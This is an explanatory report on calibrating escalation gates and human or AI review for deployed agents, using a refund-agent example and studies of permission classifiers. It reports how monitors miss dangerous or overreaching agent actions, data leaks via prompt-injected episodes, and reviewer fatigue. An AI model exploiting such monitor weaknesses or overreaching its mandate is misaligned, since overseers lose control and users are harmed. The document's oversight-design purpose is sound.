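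### The risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system may decline some cases, giving up coverage to make fewer errors on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed this as the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

Suppose the shop labels 10,000 small requests and sorts them by the agent's score. Each row of the table is one point on the risk-coverage curve.

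| Lowest score accepted | Accepted | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among newly accepted refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 5,000 | 20 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.995 | 8,000 | 104 | 80% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 9,000 | 180 | 90% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| Any | 10,000 | 350 | 100% | 3.5% | 17.0% |

The agent is overconfident, since refunds with scores between 0.99 and 0.995 were wrong 7.6 per cent of the time, but its scores still rank refunds well enough to use. The selective risk of 2.0 per cent would not have revealed the higher error rate in this range. At €40 per error, each of these refunds has an expected loss of €3.04. That is less than the €4 cost of a review but more than the €2.67 that the loss budget allows, so the shop should set the threshold at 0.995.

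*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) turns the curve into a procedure for choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with a chosen level of certainty. The procedure halves the range of possible thresholds at each step. It uses the labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the error rate at the current threshold, then loosens the threshold if the bound is below the target and tightens it otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv set thresholds for an image classifier on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. With a target of 1 per cent and a certainty of 99.9 per cent, the classifier accepted 78.6 per cent of the test images and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong. When it had to classify every image, it got about 6.5 per cent wrong.

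The curve also shows how much the shop could save by ranking small requests better. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the smallest share of cases that any method must decline to bring an error rate of μ down to a target of α. When each case is either right or wrong, that share is (μ − α)/(1 − α). If the scores ranked every error below every correct case, the shop would have to escalate only 2.2 per cent of small requests to cut its error rate from 3.5 to 1.3 per cent. It now escalates 20 per cent, so a better ranking could save at most about 26,700 reviews a year, or €107,000.

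### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a simpler rule that limits the average loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control*. Applied to the shop's small refunds, it has four steps:

1. Give each labelled case a loss at every candidate threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent would have acted alone and been wrong. It is 0 if the agent would have been right or the gate would have escalated the request.
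2. Average the losses over all n cases, including the escalated ones.
3. Adjust the average to (n/(n+1)) × observed loss + B/(n+1), where B is the largest possible loss, in this case 1.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose adjusted loss is within the limit.

The shop plans for a loss of €62,400 a year on small refunds. At €40 per error, that is 1,560 errors, or 1.04 per cent of 150,000 requests. The threshold of 0.995 produced 104 errors in 10,000 requests, exactly 1.04 per cent, but the adjusted rate is (104 + 1)/10,001, or 1.05 per cent. The shop therefore has to raise the threshold just enough to exclude one more error.

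The adjustment hardly matters with 10,000 cases, but it matters a lot with few.

| Labelled requests | Most errors allowed | Observed error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No threshold qualifies | – |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.80% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.90% |
| 10,000 | 103 | 1.03% |

With 50 cases, the adjusted loss is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, even if the agent makes no errors. The shop would have to escalate everything until it had more data.

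The limit can also be in euros, but then the cost of the worst error, however rare, determines how much data the shop needs. For large refunds, the plan allows €1,200 a year over 5,000 requests, or €0.24 per request. If the worst error costs €10,000, B/(n+1) alone exceeds €0.24 until the shop has nearly 41,700 labelled requests, which would take a little over eight years to collect.

### What the method guarantees and assumes

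The adjustment adds one imaginary case, with the worst possible loss, to stand for the next request. If the next request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, and their average loss is within the limit even with that case included, then the expected loss on the next request is also within the limit.

This guarantee is an average over both the labelled cases and the next request, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, so it may not hold for a particular threshold that the method produces. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to keep the share of missed pixels in images of gut polyps below 10 per cent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10 per cent in many splits. The shop has only one set of cases, so the threshold it sets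 could also miss its target.

A company that wants more certainty about its own threshold can use the stricter guarantee from Geifman and El-Yaniv. If the shop chose its threshold in advance and found 104 errors among 8,000 accepted refunds, it can be 95 per cent confident that selective risk is below about 1.5 per cent. It would then have to plan for a loss of up to €73,000 on small refunds, instead of €62,400.

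Conformal risk control also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future requests together would not change their joint distribution. Christmas returns, a new model or a new kind of fraud would each break this assumption.

The remaining assumption is that the loss never falls when the gate loosens. The count of wrong refunds meets this assumption because accepting more requests can only add errors. Selective risk doesn't meet it, because accepting more correct refunds lowers the error rate. If one of the first 50 accepted refunds is wrong, selective risk is 2 per cent, and accepting 50 more correct ones lowers it to 1 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can fall like this, the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

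*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk by adding a margin that depends on how far removing one labelled case moves the threshold. If removing any one of 10,000 cases moves the threshold past no more than five others, the margin is about 0.1 percentage points. The margin stays small when the scores rank errors well.

The shop can use the simpler version because its budget limits total losses. It should still check selective risk, because a gate that accepted only 1,000 of the 10,000 requests and got 100 of those wrong would pass the test.

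### Why the unit is the episode

An agent usually takes many harmless actions for each harmful one, so a per-action rate of harm can make it look safer than it is. If the refund agent takes eight actions per request and pays the wrong amount in one request out of 50, only 0.25 per cent of its actions are wrong, but 2 per cent of its customers get the wrong refund.

Some published methods control the rate per action. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, applies conformal risk control to each proposed action, and a user can set the limit at 1 per cent.

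In the main example of *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Each action can look harmless alone, and the leak appears only when someone connects the email to the certificate. The method therefore gives each episode a single loss, which is 1 if any harm occurred before the gate stopped the agent, regardless of later recovery.

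Yu and colleagues set the threshold by replaying recorded episodes. A program gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate stops the episode before the first action that scores above the threshold. Loosening the threshold lets each episode run longer, so it can't reduce the loss, which lets them use conformal risk control. Actions within an episode may depend on each other in any way, because only whole episodes have to be exchangeable.

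The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Yu and colleagues recorded 984 episodes for each of two 14-billion-parameter models. They randomly split each model's episodes into 492 for setting the threshold and 492 for testing it, and repeated the split 200 times. The table shows the average results with a limit of 5 per cent.

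| Model | Harm per action, gate set per action | Episodes with harm, gate set per action | Episodes with harm, gate set per episode | Episodes with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 22.5% |

With Qwen2.5, the per-action gate met its own limit but prevented nothing. Part of the difference between the gates may come from their inputs, since the per-action gate scored only the current proposal and the other gate also used earlier records.

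At the 5 per cent limit, the safer gate stopped about half of Qwen2.5's episodes and 99 per cent of Qwen3's. It scored only earlier records with a traceable link to the proposed action, such as a shared file or account number. On AgentDojo, a random selection of the same number of records did about as well, and with it Qwen2.5 completed 16.8 per cent of tasks without handing over, compared with 43.6 per cent without a gate.

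Choosing the right records mattered more in a test that Yu and colleagues built from 80 leaks and 240 harmless lookalikes. Every gate stopped all the leaks. A gate that saw only the current action also stopped two-thirds of the harmless episodes, a gate that saw the whole history stopped one-third, and G-CARB stopped none. Real work would contain a different mix of cases, and the matching rules might miss a leak that an agent paraphrased. Nobody has independently checked the rules that decide which episodes count as harmful.

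Replaying the refund agent's old episodes is accurate only if the gate has no effect on an episode until it stops the agent. If the gate requests a photo from the customer and then lets the agent continue, the rest of the episode will differ from the recording. The shop has to run that version of the gate and record new episodes before it can set the threshold.

The loss must also cover mistakes that the final result hides. Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove in *ToolChain-CRC* that limiting visible errors in an agent's final answer does not limit errors in the searches and tool calls behind it. For example, if the refund agent paid the right amount after opening another customer's record, a check of the payment alone would count that episode as a success. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes the same approach with robots, judging the threshold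 for requesting expert help by whether the whole task succeeds.

### Setting an escalation rate instead

A company with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to choose how many cases to escalate. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) do this in *LEASH*, a system where a small, cheap model operates a computer and hands difficult tasks to a stronger model. An uncertainty score measures whether the small model's internal state looks more like its past failures or its past successes. The scores only rank tasks, so the researchers set each threshold to escalate a chosen share of past tasks and make no claim about the failure rate.

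LEASH has one gate before the task starts and another that checks every action. If the first gate escalates a share p₁ of tasks and the overall target is p, the second has to escalate (p − p₁)/(1 − p₁) of the remaining tasks. For a target of 40 per cent with 20 per cent escalated at the start, that is 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. The second gate's threshold has to be based on the highest action score in each past run, because a single action above the threshold escalates the task. A threshold based on the average action would escalate far too many tasks.

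On OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 37.4 per cent of tasks alone. LEASH escalated 64.1 per cent of tasks to the strong model, Claude Opus 5, and completed 73.7 per cent overall at $0.41 per task. When a similar share was escalated at random, the completion rate was 61.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 alone completed 72.9 per cent at $0.51 per task.

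Choosing which tasks to escalate accounts for only part of that 12-point advantage over random escalation. LEASH also monitors the strong model after the handover. Without this monitoring, LEASH completed 67.9 per cent of tasks. The scores were modest predictors, with a ranking accuracy during a task of 0.61 for one model and 0.58 for another, where 0.5 is random guessing.

An escalation target controls the workload but not the losses. Suppose the shop always escalates the riskiest 20 per cent of small requests, and a change in the returns policy doubles the agent's selective risk from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Reviewers would see the same number of requests, but the expected loss would rise from €62,400 to €124,800. If reviewers are scarce, the shop can start from an escalation rate, but it must then check on labelled cases that the resulting loss fits the budget.

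### Finding situations with too little history

A company can check whether its records contain enough examples to test an agent before building one. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) did this in *The Stochastic Gap* by counting how often each action followed each situation in a multinational's purchasing log, which contains about 1.6 million events from 251,734 purchases.

The result depends on how finely the analyst describes a situation. When Pal and Bhattacharya defined situations only by the current activity, such as "record invoice", there were 42, and 3.2 per cent of steps belonged to combinations of situation and next action with fewer than 1,000 examples. When they added the type of item, the invoice rule, the value and whether a person or a system was acting, there were 668 situations and that share rose to 12.5 per cent. Similarly, a refund log could appear to have enough cases of damaged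 furniture until someone counted furniture bought with a voucher separately.

Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated a gate that escalates a step if the situation is rare, the value is high or the next action is hard to predict. They measured predictability by entropy, which is 2 bits when four next actions are equally likely. With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2 per cent of steps could run without a person, but only 49.6 per cent of purchases could run from start to finish without one. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3 and 7.1 per cent. A company that uses the rate per step to budget for reviewers would underestimate how many cases need a person.

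A fairer test used a simple simulated agent that always chose the most common next action. It was built from the earliest 80 per cent of purchases and tested on the latest 20 per cent. At a threshold of 2 bits, the estimate from the log was that 67.5 per cent of the agent's unreviewed steps would match what happened, and 63.7 per cent did. The gate left 42.3 per cent of the later purchases entirely to the agent, but the agent completed only 16.1 per cent of all purchases with no escalation and no mismatch.

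The simulation counts an action as correct if it matches what the company did at the time. But staff may have been wrong, and a good agent might do better than the most common action. The audit is therefore more useful for finding situations with too few examples than for predicting how well a real agent would perform.

### How many cases are enough

The shop has the least evidence on large refunds, where it needs the most. The thresholds that fit the loss budget allow an error rate of at most 0.133 per cent on these refunds.

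If the agent makes no errors in m cases, the exact bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use becomes (1 − b)^m = 0.05, where b is the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence. For a limit of 0.133 per cent, the agent must complete about 2,250 cases without an error. Dividing 3 by the limit gives roughly the same number.

| Request | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free cases needed | Unreviewed refunds a year | Time to collect them |
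|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6.67% | 44 | 120,000 | About 3 hours |
| Medium | 1.33% | 224 | 27,000 | 3 days |
| Large | 0.133% | About 2,250 | 750 | 3 years |

The agent will make some errors on small and medium refunds, so the shop needs more cases there than the table shows, but it can collect them quickly. For large refunds, even three years of cases may not be enough. If the true error rate is 0.08 per cent, as the shop assumed, the chance of no errors in 2,250 refunds is only 17 per cent. One error raises the requirement to about 3,560 cases, which would take nearly five years to collect.

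After one error-free year, the shop could conclude only that the error rate on large refunds is below 0.4 per cent. At 0.4 per cent, the expected loss would be €8 per refund, twice the cost of a review.

Reviewing those 750 refunds as well would cost €3,000 a year and prevent an expected loss of €1,200. The shop would pay a net €1,800 a year, a small amount to avoid relying on an error rate it can't verify.

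Pooling groups does not solve the problem. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each kind of field in an agent's tool calls its own threshold and risk budget, and pools high-risk kinds that have too few cases to certify separately. If the shop pooled medium and large refunds, it would have 27,750 cases a year, but 97 per cent would be medium, so a low error rate in the pool would be almost no evidence about the error rate for large refunds.

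### Thresholds tuned on their own test data

Engineers usually test a gate more than once, changing the instructions, the score or the threshold and rerunning the same past cases. Suppose they try 20 versions that are all slightly too risky, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), on auditing systems that search large collections, treats a certificate as void if anyone used the audit labels to build, tune or select what it certifies. The shop should therefore divide its labelled cases into three groups. Engineers can use the first as often as they like to improve the agent and its scores, and the second to set the threshold. The third is for testing the final version and should stay unopened until then. If that version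 fails, the shop needs new cases for the next attempt.

Some methods can validly test several thresholds on one group of cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the permitted chance of a false pass among all the thresholds their procedure tries (13 for 5,000 cases). Kotte starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it one step at a time and stops at the first failure. This method needs no correction for testing several thresholds because their order is fixed in advance.

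The shop should also keep related cases in the same group. If 30 similar claims from one fraudster were split across all three groups, the agent would seem to handle new fraud well when it was only handling the same fraud again.

### When new requests differ from old ones

Even a properly tested threshold can fail on a different kind of work. Kotte set thresholds for language models on one data set and applied them to another, in cases where the models' error rate without a gate was above the target. The error rate with the threshold still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusted the threshold after each result also failed in 14, although it helped when conditions changed gradually.

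Theory gives little assurance when the next case may differ from past ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most B, the largest possible loss, times the sum of the differences between each past case's distribution and the next case's. With 10,000 past cases, a difference of only 0.01 per cent each makes that sum 1, so the bound allows an excess of B and rules out no result.

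A random split of old cases hides this problem, because the test cases come from the same months as the rest. The shop should test on the most recent requests instead, as Pal and Bhattacharya did with purchases. If it sets the threshold on requests from January to September and tests it on October and November, it will see some of the effect of new products and customers, but not the effect of Christmas.

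Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble current ones, then calculate how many equally weighted cases the weighted sample is equivalent to. This effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose the shop prepares for Christmas by giving 1,000 requests from last December a weight of 1 and 9,000 others a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size is 1,900²/1,090, or about 3,300. If the effective sample size is very small, the threshold depends mostly on a few cases, and the shop should escalate more requests until it has better data.

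### Random audits of accepted refunds

Once the agent is live, staff have to keep checking a random sample of the refunds it decided alone, because reviewers otherwise see only the escalated ones.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by confidence, check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. The confidence figures do not need to be calibrated, because they are used only to sort answers into groups.

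Of the shop's 120,000 unreviewed small refunds, 75,000 have scores of at least 0.999 and 45,000 have lower scores. Suppose staff check 500 from each group and find 2 errors in the first and 14 in the second. That is 16 errors in 1,000, or 1.6 per cent, which is too high an estimate because the riskier second group makes up half the sample but only 37.5 per cent of the refunds. Weighting each group's error rate (0.4 and 2.8 per cent) by its share of the refunds (62.5 and 37.5 per cent) gives the correct estimate of 1.3 per cent.

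How staff divide the sample among confidence groups affects the precision of the estimate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it had answered 80.5 per cent correctly. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimate was 4.6 percentage points when they checked the same number from every group and 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. The errors differed because some groups contained very few answers.

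A second AI model could check far more refunds than staff can, but people would first have to measure how often it is wrong. In the same study, each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven. Even under favourable assumptions, a judge reduced the number of human checks in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On a harder test with images, a judge did not reduce the number in any pairing.

A judge can be accurate overall and still miss most errors if errors are rare. Suppose a judge approves 98 per cent of correct refunds and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If 1.3 per cent of refunds are wrong, it is right about 97 per cent of the time, even though it misses six in ten errors. Before using such a judge, the shop should test it on refunds that staff already know to be wrong.

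## Human and automated reviewers of escalated actions

The European shop's thresholds assume that reviewers catch every wrong refund the gate escalates, but real reviewers often miss errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. When reviewers miss errors, each escalation prevents less loss, so the cheapest threshold falls. If they miss too many, no threshold keeps the agent within its loss budget.

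### How missed errors change the threshold

Let m be the share of wrong actions that a reviewer approves. Escalating an action costs the review plus the errors that get past it:

c_r + m × (1 − p) × c_e

Acting without review has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_e, as before. The agent should act when this is the smaller amount, which happens when

p > 1 − c_r/((1 − m) × c_e)

| Request | Threshold if reviewers miss nothing | If they miss 20% of errors | If they miss 50% |
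|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.96 |
| Large | 0.998 | 0.9975 | 0.996 |

At a confidence of 0.80, a small refund has an expected loss of €8. A reviewer who catches half of all errors prevents €4 of that loss, which equals the cost of the review. If reviewers missed 90 per cent of errors, reviewing a small refund would prevent at most €4 of loss, even if the agent were certain to be wrong, so the review could never save more than it costs.

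The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a correct refund. If they reject 2 per cent of correct refunds and each wrong rejection costs €40, the threshold for small refunds at m = 0.5 falls further, to about 0.77.

It also assumes that the reviewer only approves or rejects what the agent proposes. Staff who instead decide a case from scratch can be wrong even when the agent was right. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), a paper on systems that hand cases to experts, gives each handover a fixed cost plus a penalty if the expert is wrong. For the retailer, this again means subtracting the staff's error rate from the break-even threshold. If staff got 5 per cent of small requests wrong, the threshold would be 0.85.

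### When review cannot meet the loss budget

The lower thresholds minimise total cost but let more errors through. The shop's planned loss is only €200 below its budget, which leaves room for five small errors.

Far more than five errors reach the reviewers. When the shop tested the agent on 10,000 small requests, the agent got 350 wrong, and 246 of those had confidence scores below the threshold of 0.995. At 150,000 requests a year, reviewers would see 3,690 wrong refunds worth €147,600. The next table adds the errors reviewers miss to the errors the agent makes without review. The shop's plan allows €62,400 for small refunds.

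| Threshold for small refunds | Reviews a year | Loss if reviewers miss nothing | Loss if they miss 20% | Loss if they miss 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 30,000 | €62,400 | €91,920 | €136,200 |
| 0.999 | 75,000 | €12,000 | €51,600 | €111,000 |
| Review everything | 150,000 | €0 | €42,000 | €105,000 |

If reviewers miss 20 per cent of errors, the shop can meet its limit by raising the threshold to 0.999, although the extra 45,000 reviews would cost €180,000 a year. If they miss half, reviewing every small request still leaves a loss of €105,000, which exceeds the budget for all refunds. If they miss more than about 30 per cent, no threshold keeps losses from small refunds within the €62,400 limit.

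The shop then has to improve its reviews, block some actions or ask for a larger budget. Two reviewers who each miss half of all errors would together miss a quarter, if their misses are independent. With a threshold of 0.999, the loss would then be €61,500. But the shop would have to pay for two reviews of each of the 75,000 requests, and a convincing fake photo may fool both reviewers.

Blocking makes sense for actions the shop can do without. Suppose an agent proposes €40 goodwill vouchers, a wrong one loses the full amount, and withholding a voucher costs an average of €5 in goodwill. With perfect reviewers, the gate should escalate every voucher with a confidence below 0.90, because a €4 review costs less than sending or blocking it. With reviewers who miss half of all errors, escalating is never the cheapest choice, so the gate should send vouchers with a confidence above 0.875 and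 block the rest.

A blocked refund still leaves a customer waiting for an answer. The shop could instead have staff, not the agent, decide the most error-prone kinds of refund claims from scratch.

### What 52,250 reviews take in staff time

At six minutes each, the 52,250 reviews in the shop's plan take 5,225 hours a year. If each full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing, the shop needs about three and a half of them. The €209,000 review cost consists of €156,750 in wages and €52,250 for the time customers spend waiting.

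The average is 143 reviews a day, but requests do not arrive evenly. If volume doubles after Christmas, the reviewers have 29 hours of work a day. They can let the queue grow, or spend less than six minutes on each request and miss more errors.

Because of this second effect, a stricter threshold can increase losses. Raising the threshold for small refunds from 0.995 to 0.999 increases the number of reviews from 30,000 to 75,000. If the same staff do all the reviews and start missing 50 per cent of errors instead of 20 per cent, the loss rises from €91,920 to €111,000.

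### A model of reviewer fatigue

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets worse as the number of reviews grows. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20 per cent:

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

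Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An AI model and fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and the gate escalated those that reached the threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | If the gate escalates everything |
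|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. The reviewer in the model also never rests, so the results fit one long session better than a year of shifts. The share of dangerous actions that get through is high partly because the risk scores poorly separated safe actions from dangerous ones.

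The shop can't use 64 per cent as a target, but the model shows that it needs to measure whether m rises with the workload. If m stays constant, more reviews always mean fewer losses, but if it rises, then beyond some point another review increases losses.

Turan also examined whether reviewers agree on what is dangerous. Three simulated reviewers, each an AI model told to be either cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, labelled all 125 actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

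The miss rate m is hard to define when reviewers disagree about which approvals were errors. A retailer's returns policy settles many refund cases, but two employees can still disagree about whether a customer or a courier broke a lamp. The retailer has to decide on the right answer to such cases before it can count anyone's misses.

### A test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, gave the figure as 93 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of plans when the agent presents a plan instead of a single command.

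To measure how often reviewers approve dangerous commands, someone has to know which commands are dangerous. The approval rate alone is not enough, because most commands are safe.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. That command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

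| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier blocked it | 137 |
| Only the classifier blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This drop supports the idea that reviewers tire, although people with long sessions may also have differed from those with short ones. The 17 per cent rate also suggests that Turan's model, in which fresh reviewers catch everything, overestimates them.

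If the retailer's staff missed the same share of errors as these testers, m would be 0.86 and the threshold for small refunds would be about 0.26. The agent would have to be wrong nearly three times out of four before a review was worth €4.

There are good reasons to expect the retailer's staff to do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had no code or data of their own to lose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and their main job was coding, whereas a refund reviewer's is to find wrong refunds. The study also measured only how testers handled dangerous commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic sells the product that did better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether people learn from their misses.

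Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

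### People reviewing everyday tasks

In a smaller study, people outside software missed a smaller but still large share of errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

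| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| An AI model first approves actions it considers safe | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| The person's own rules decide first | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The AI model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, so only people were responsible for the misses in that group. Fewer requests did not make people stricter. But even 18 requests is far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue.

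Participants who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions sent to them for approval. Yan added more people to this group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison. The result is a reason for companies not to use "ask" as the default for difficult decisions, since it only postpones the decision to a moment when someone has a few seconds to make it. People who decided on every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each.

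Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Participants who decided on every action approved a call to the airport 88 per cent of the time and a public post about the user's travels 21 per cent of the time. Many people might welcome the unrequested call. At the retailer, however, the returns policy determines whether a refund is wrong, regardless of the reviewer's preference.

### Measuring and improving review

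The retailer can measure m as Anthropic does, by adding known errors to the review queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such tests and limits on how many approvals a reviewer handles per hour. When reviewers reach their limit, the retailer can pause less important agents or add staff.

About 250 test cases would be enough for a useful estimate. If reviewers caught 200 of them, the estimate of m would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 25. Reviewing the cases at six minutes each would take 25 hours and cost €750. The retailer could use old refunds that staff later found to be wrong, and the payment system would have to ignore any approvals. The cases should include errors the agent made with confidence, since whatever misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

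What the reviewer sees also affects m. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A refund reviewer who sees only "refund approved by agent, confirm?" has the same problem. The request should show the amount, the evidence and the clause of the returns policy that applies.

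More detail does not always help reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small but important errors when the display listed every step the agent had taken.

### How accurate Anthropic's classifier is

A company can also have another AI model review escalated actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's classifier makes most permission decisions instead of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something it should block.

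Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions at more length. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent. The second stage reduced that to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

Using the second stage, like setting a threshold, implies a judgment about how harmful a miss is compared with a wrong block. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage causes about one more miss and prevents about 810 wrong blocks. It is worth having if a miss does less harm than about 780 wrong blocks. That may be true if the miss misplaces a file, but not if it deletes a customer database.

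The 17 per cent comes from nine misses in only 52 cases where the agent had gone further than an employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent. Tests on other kinds of cases gave very different results. The highest rates come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on ambiguous requests.

| Test cases | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
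|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees | – | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Real actions that went too far | 17% of 52 | – |
| Artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier checked | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in which the agent had to work out which items the user meant. The correct items were next to very similar ones that the agent was not allowed to touch. An action counted as unsafe if it affected any of the off-limits items, even if it looked routine. To recognise the error, a reviewer would have to know which items belonged to the user. The commands in the tester study, by contrast, were obviously dangerous.

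The 81 per cent figure covers the whole permission system, including actions that it allows without consulting the classifier. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the two tests used such different cases. They ran a stress test in a simulated environment with one agent model. Another AI model judged which actions were unsafe, and it agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The classifier may also have improved since April 2026. After Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, the share of artificial attacks it missed in tests by the safety lab Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

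The retailer's wrong refunds are likely to resemble the ambiguous requests more than the obvious dangers. A $60 refund for a broken lamp looks the same whether the customer or the courier broke it. A low miss rate on dangerous commands is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would review refunds.

Anthropic describes the classifier as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. Companies that use it leave some actions to human reviewers, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). An engineer at Garner Health does not let it approve messages to other people, and one at the payroll company Gusto checks every change to production systems by hand. About 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions include a blocked action, but that figure does not show how many blocks were correct.

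### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can edit files and run commands freely within a restricted area called a sandbox. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that few decisions were left for people in a sample of OpenAI's own use.

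| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

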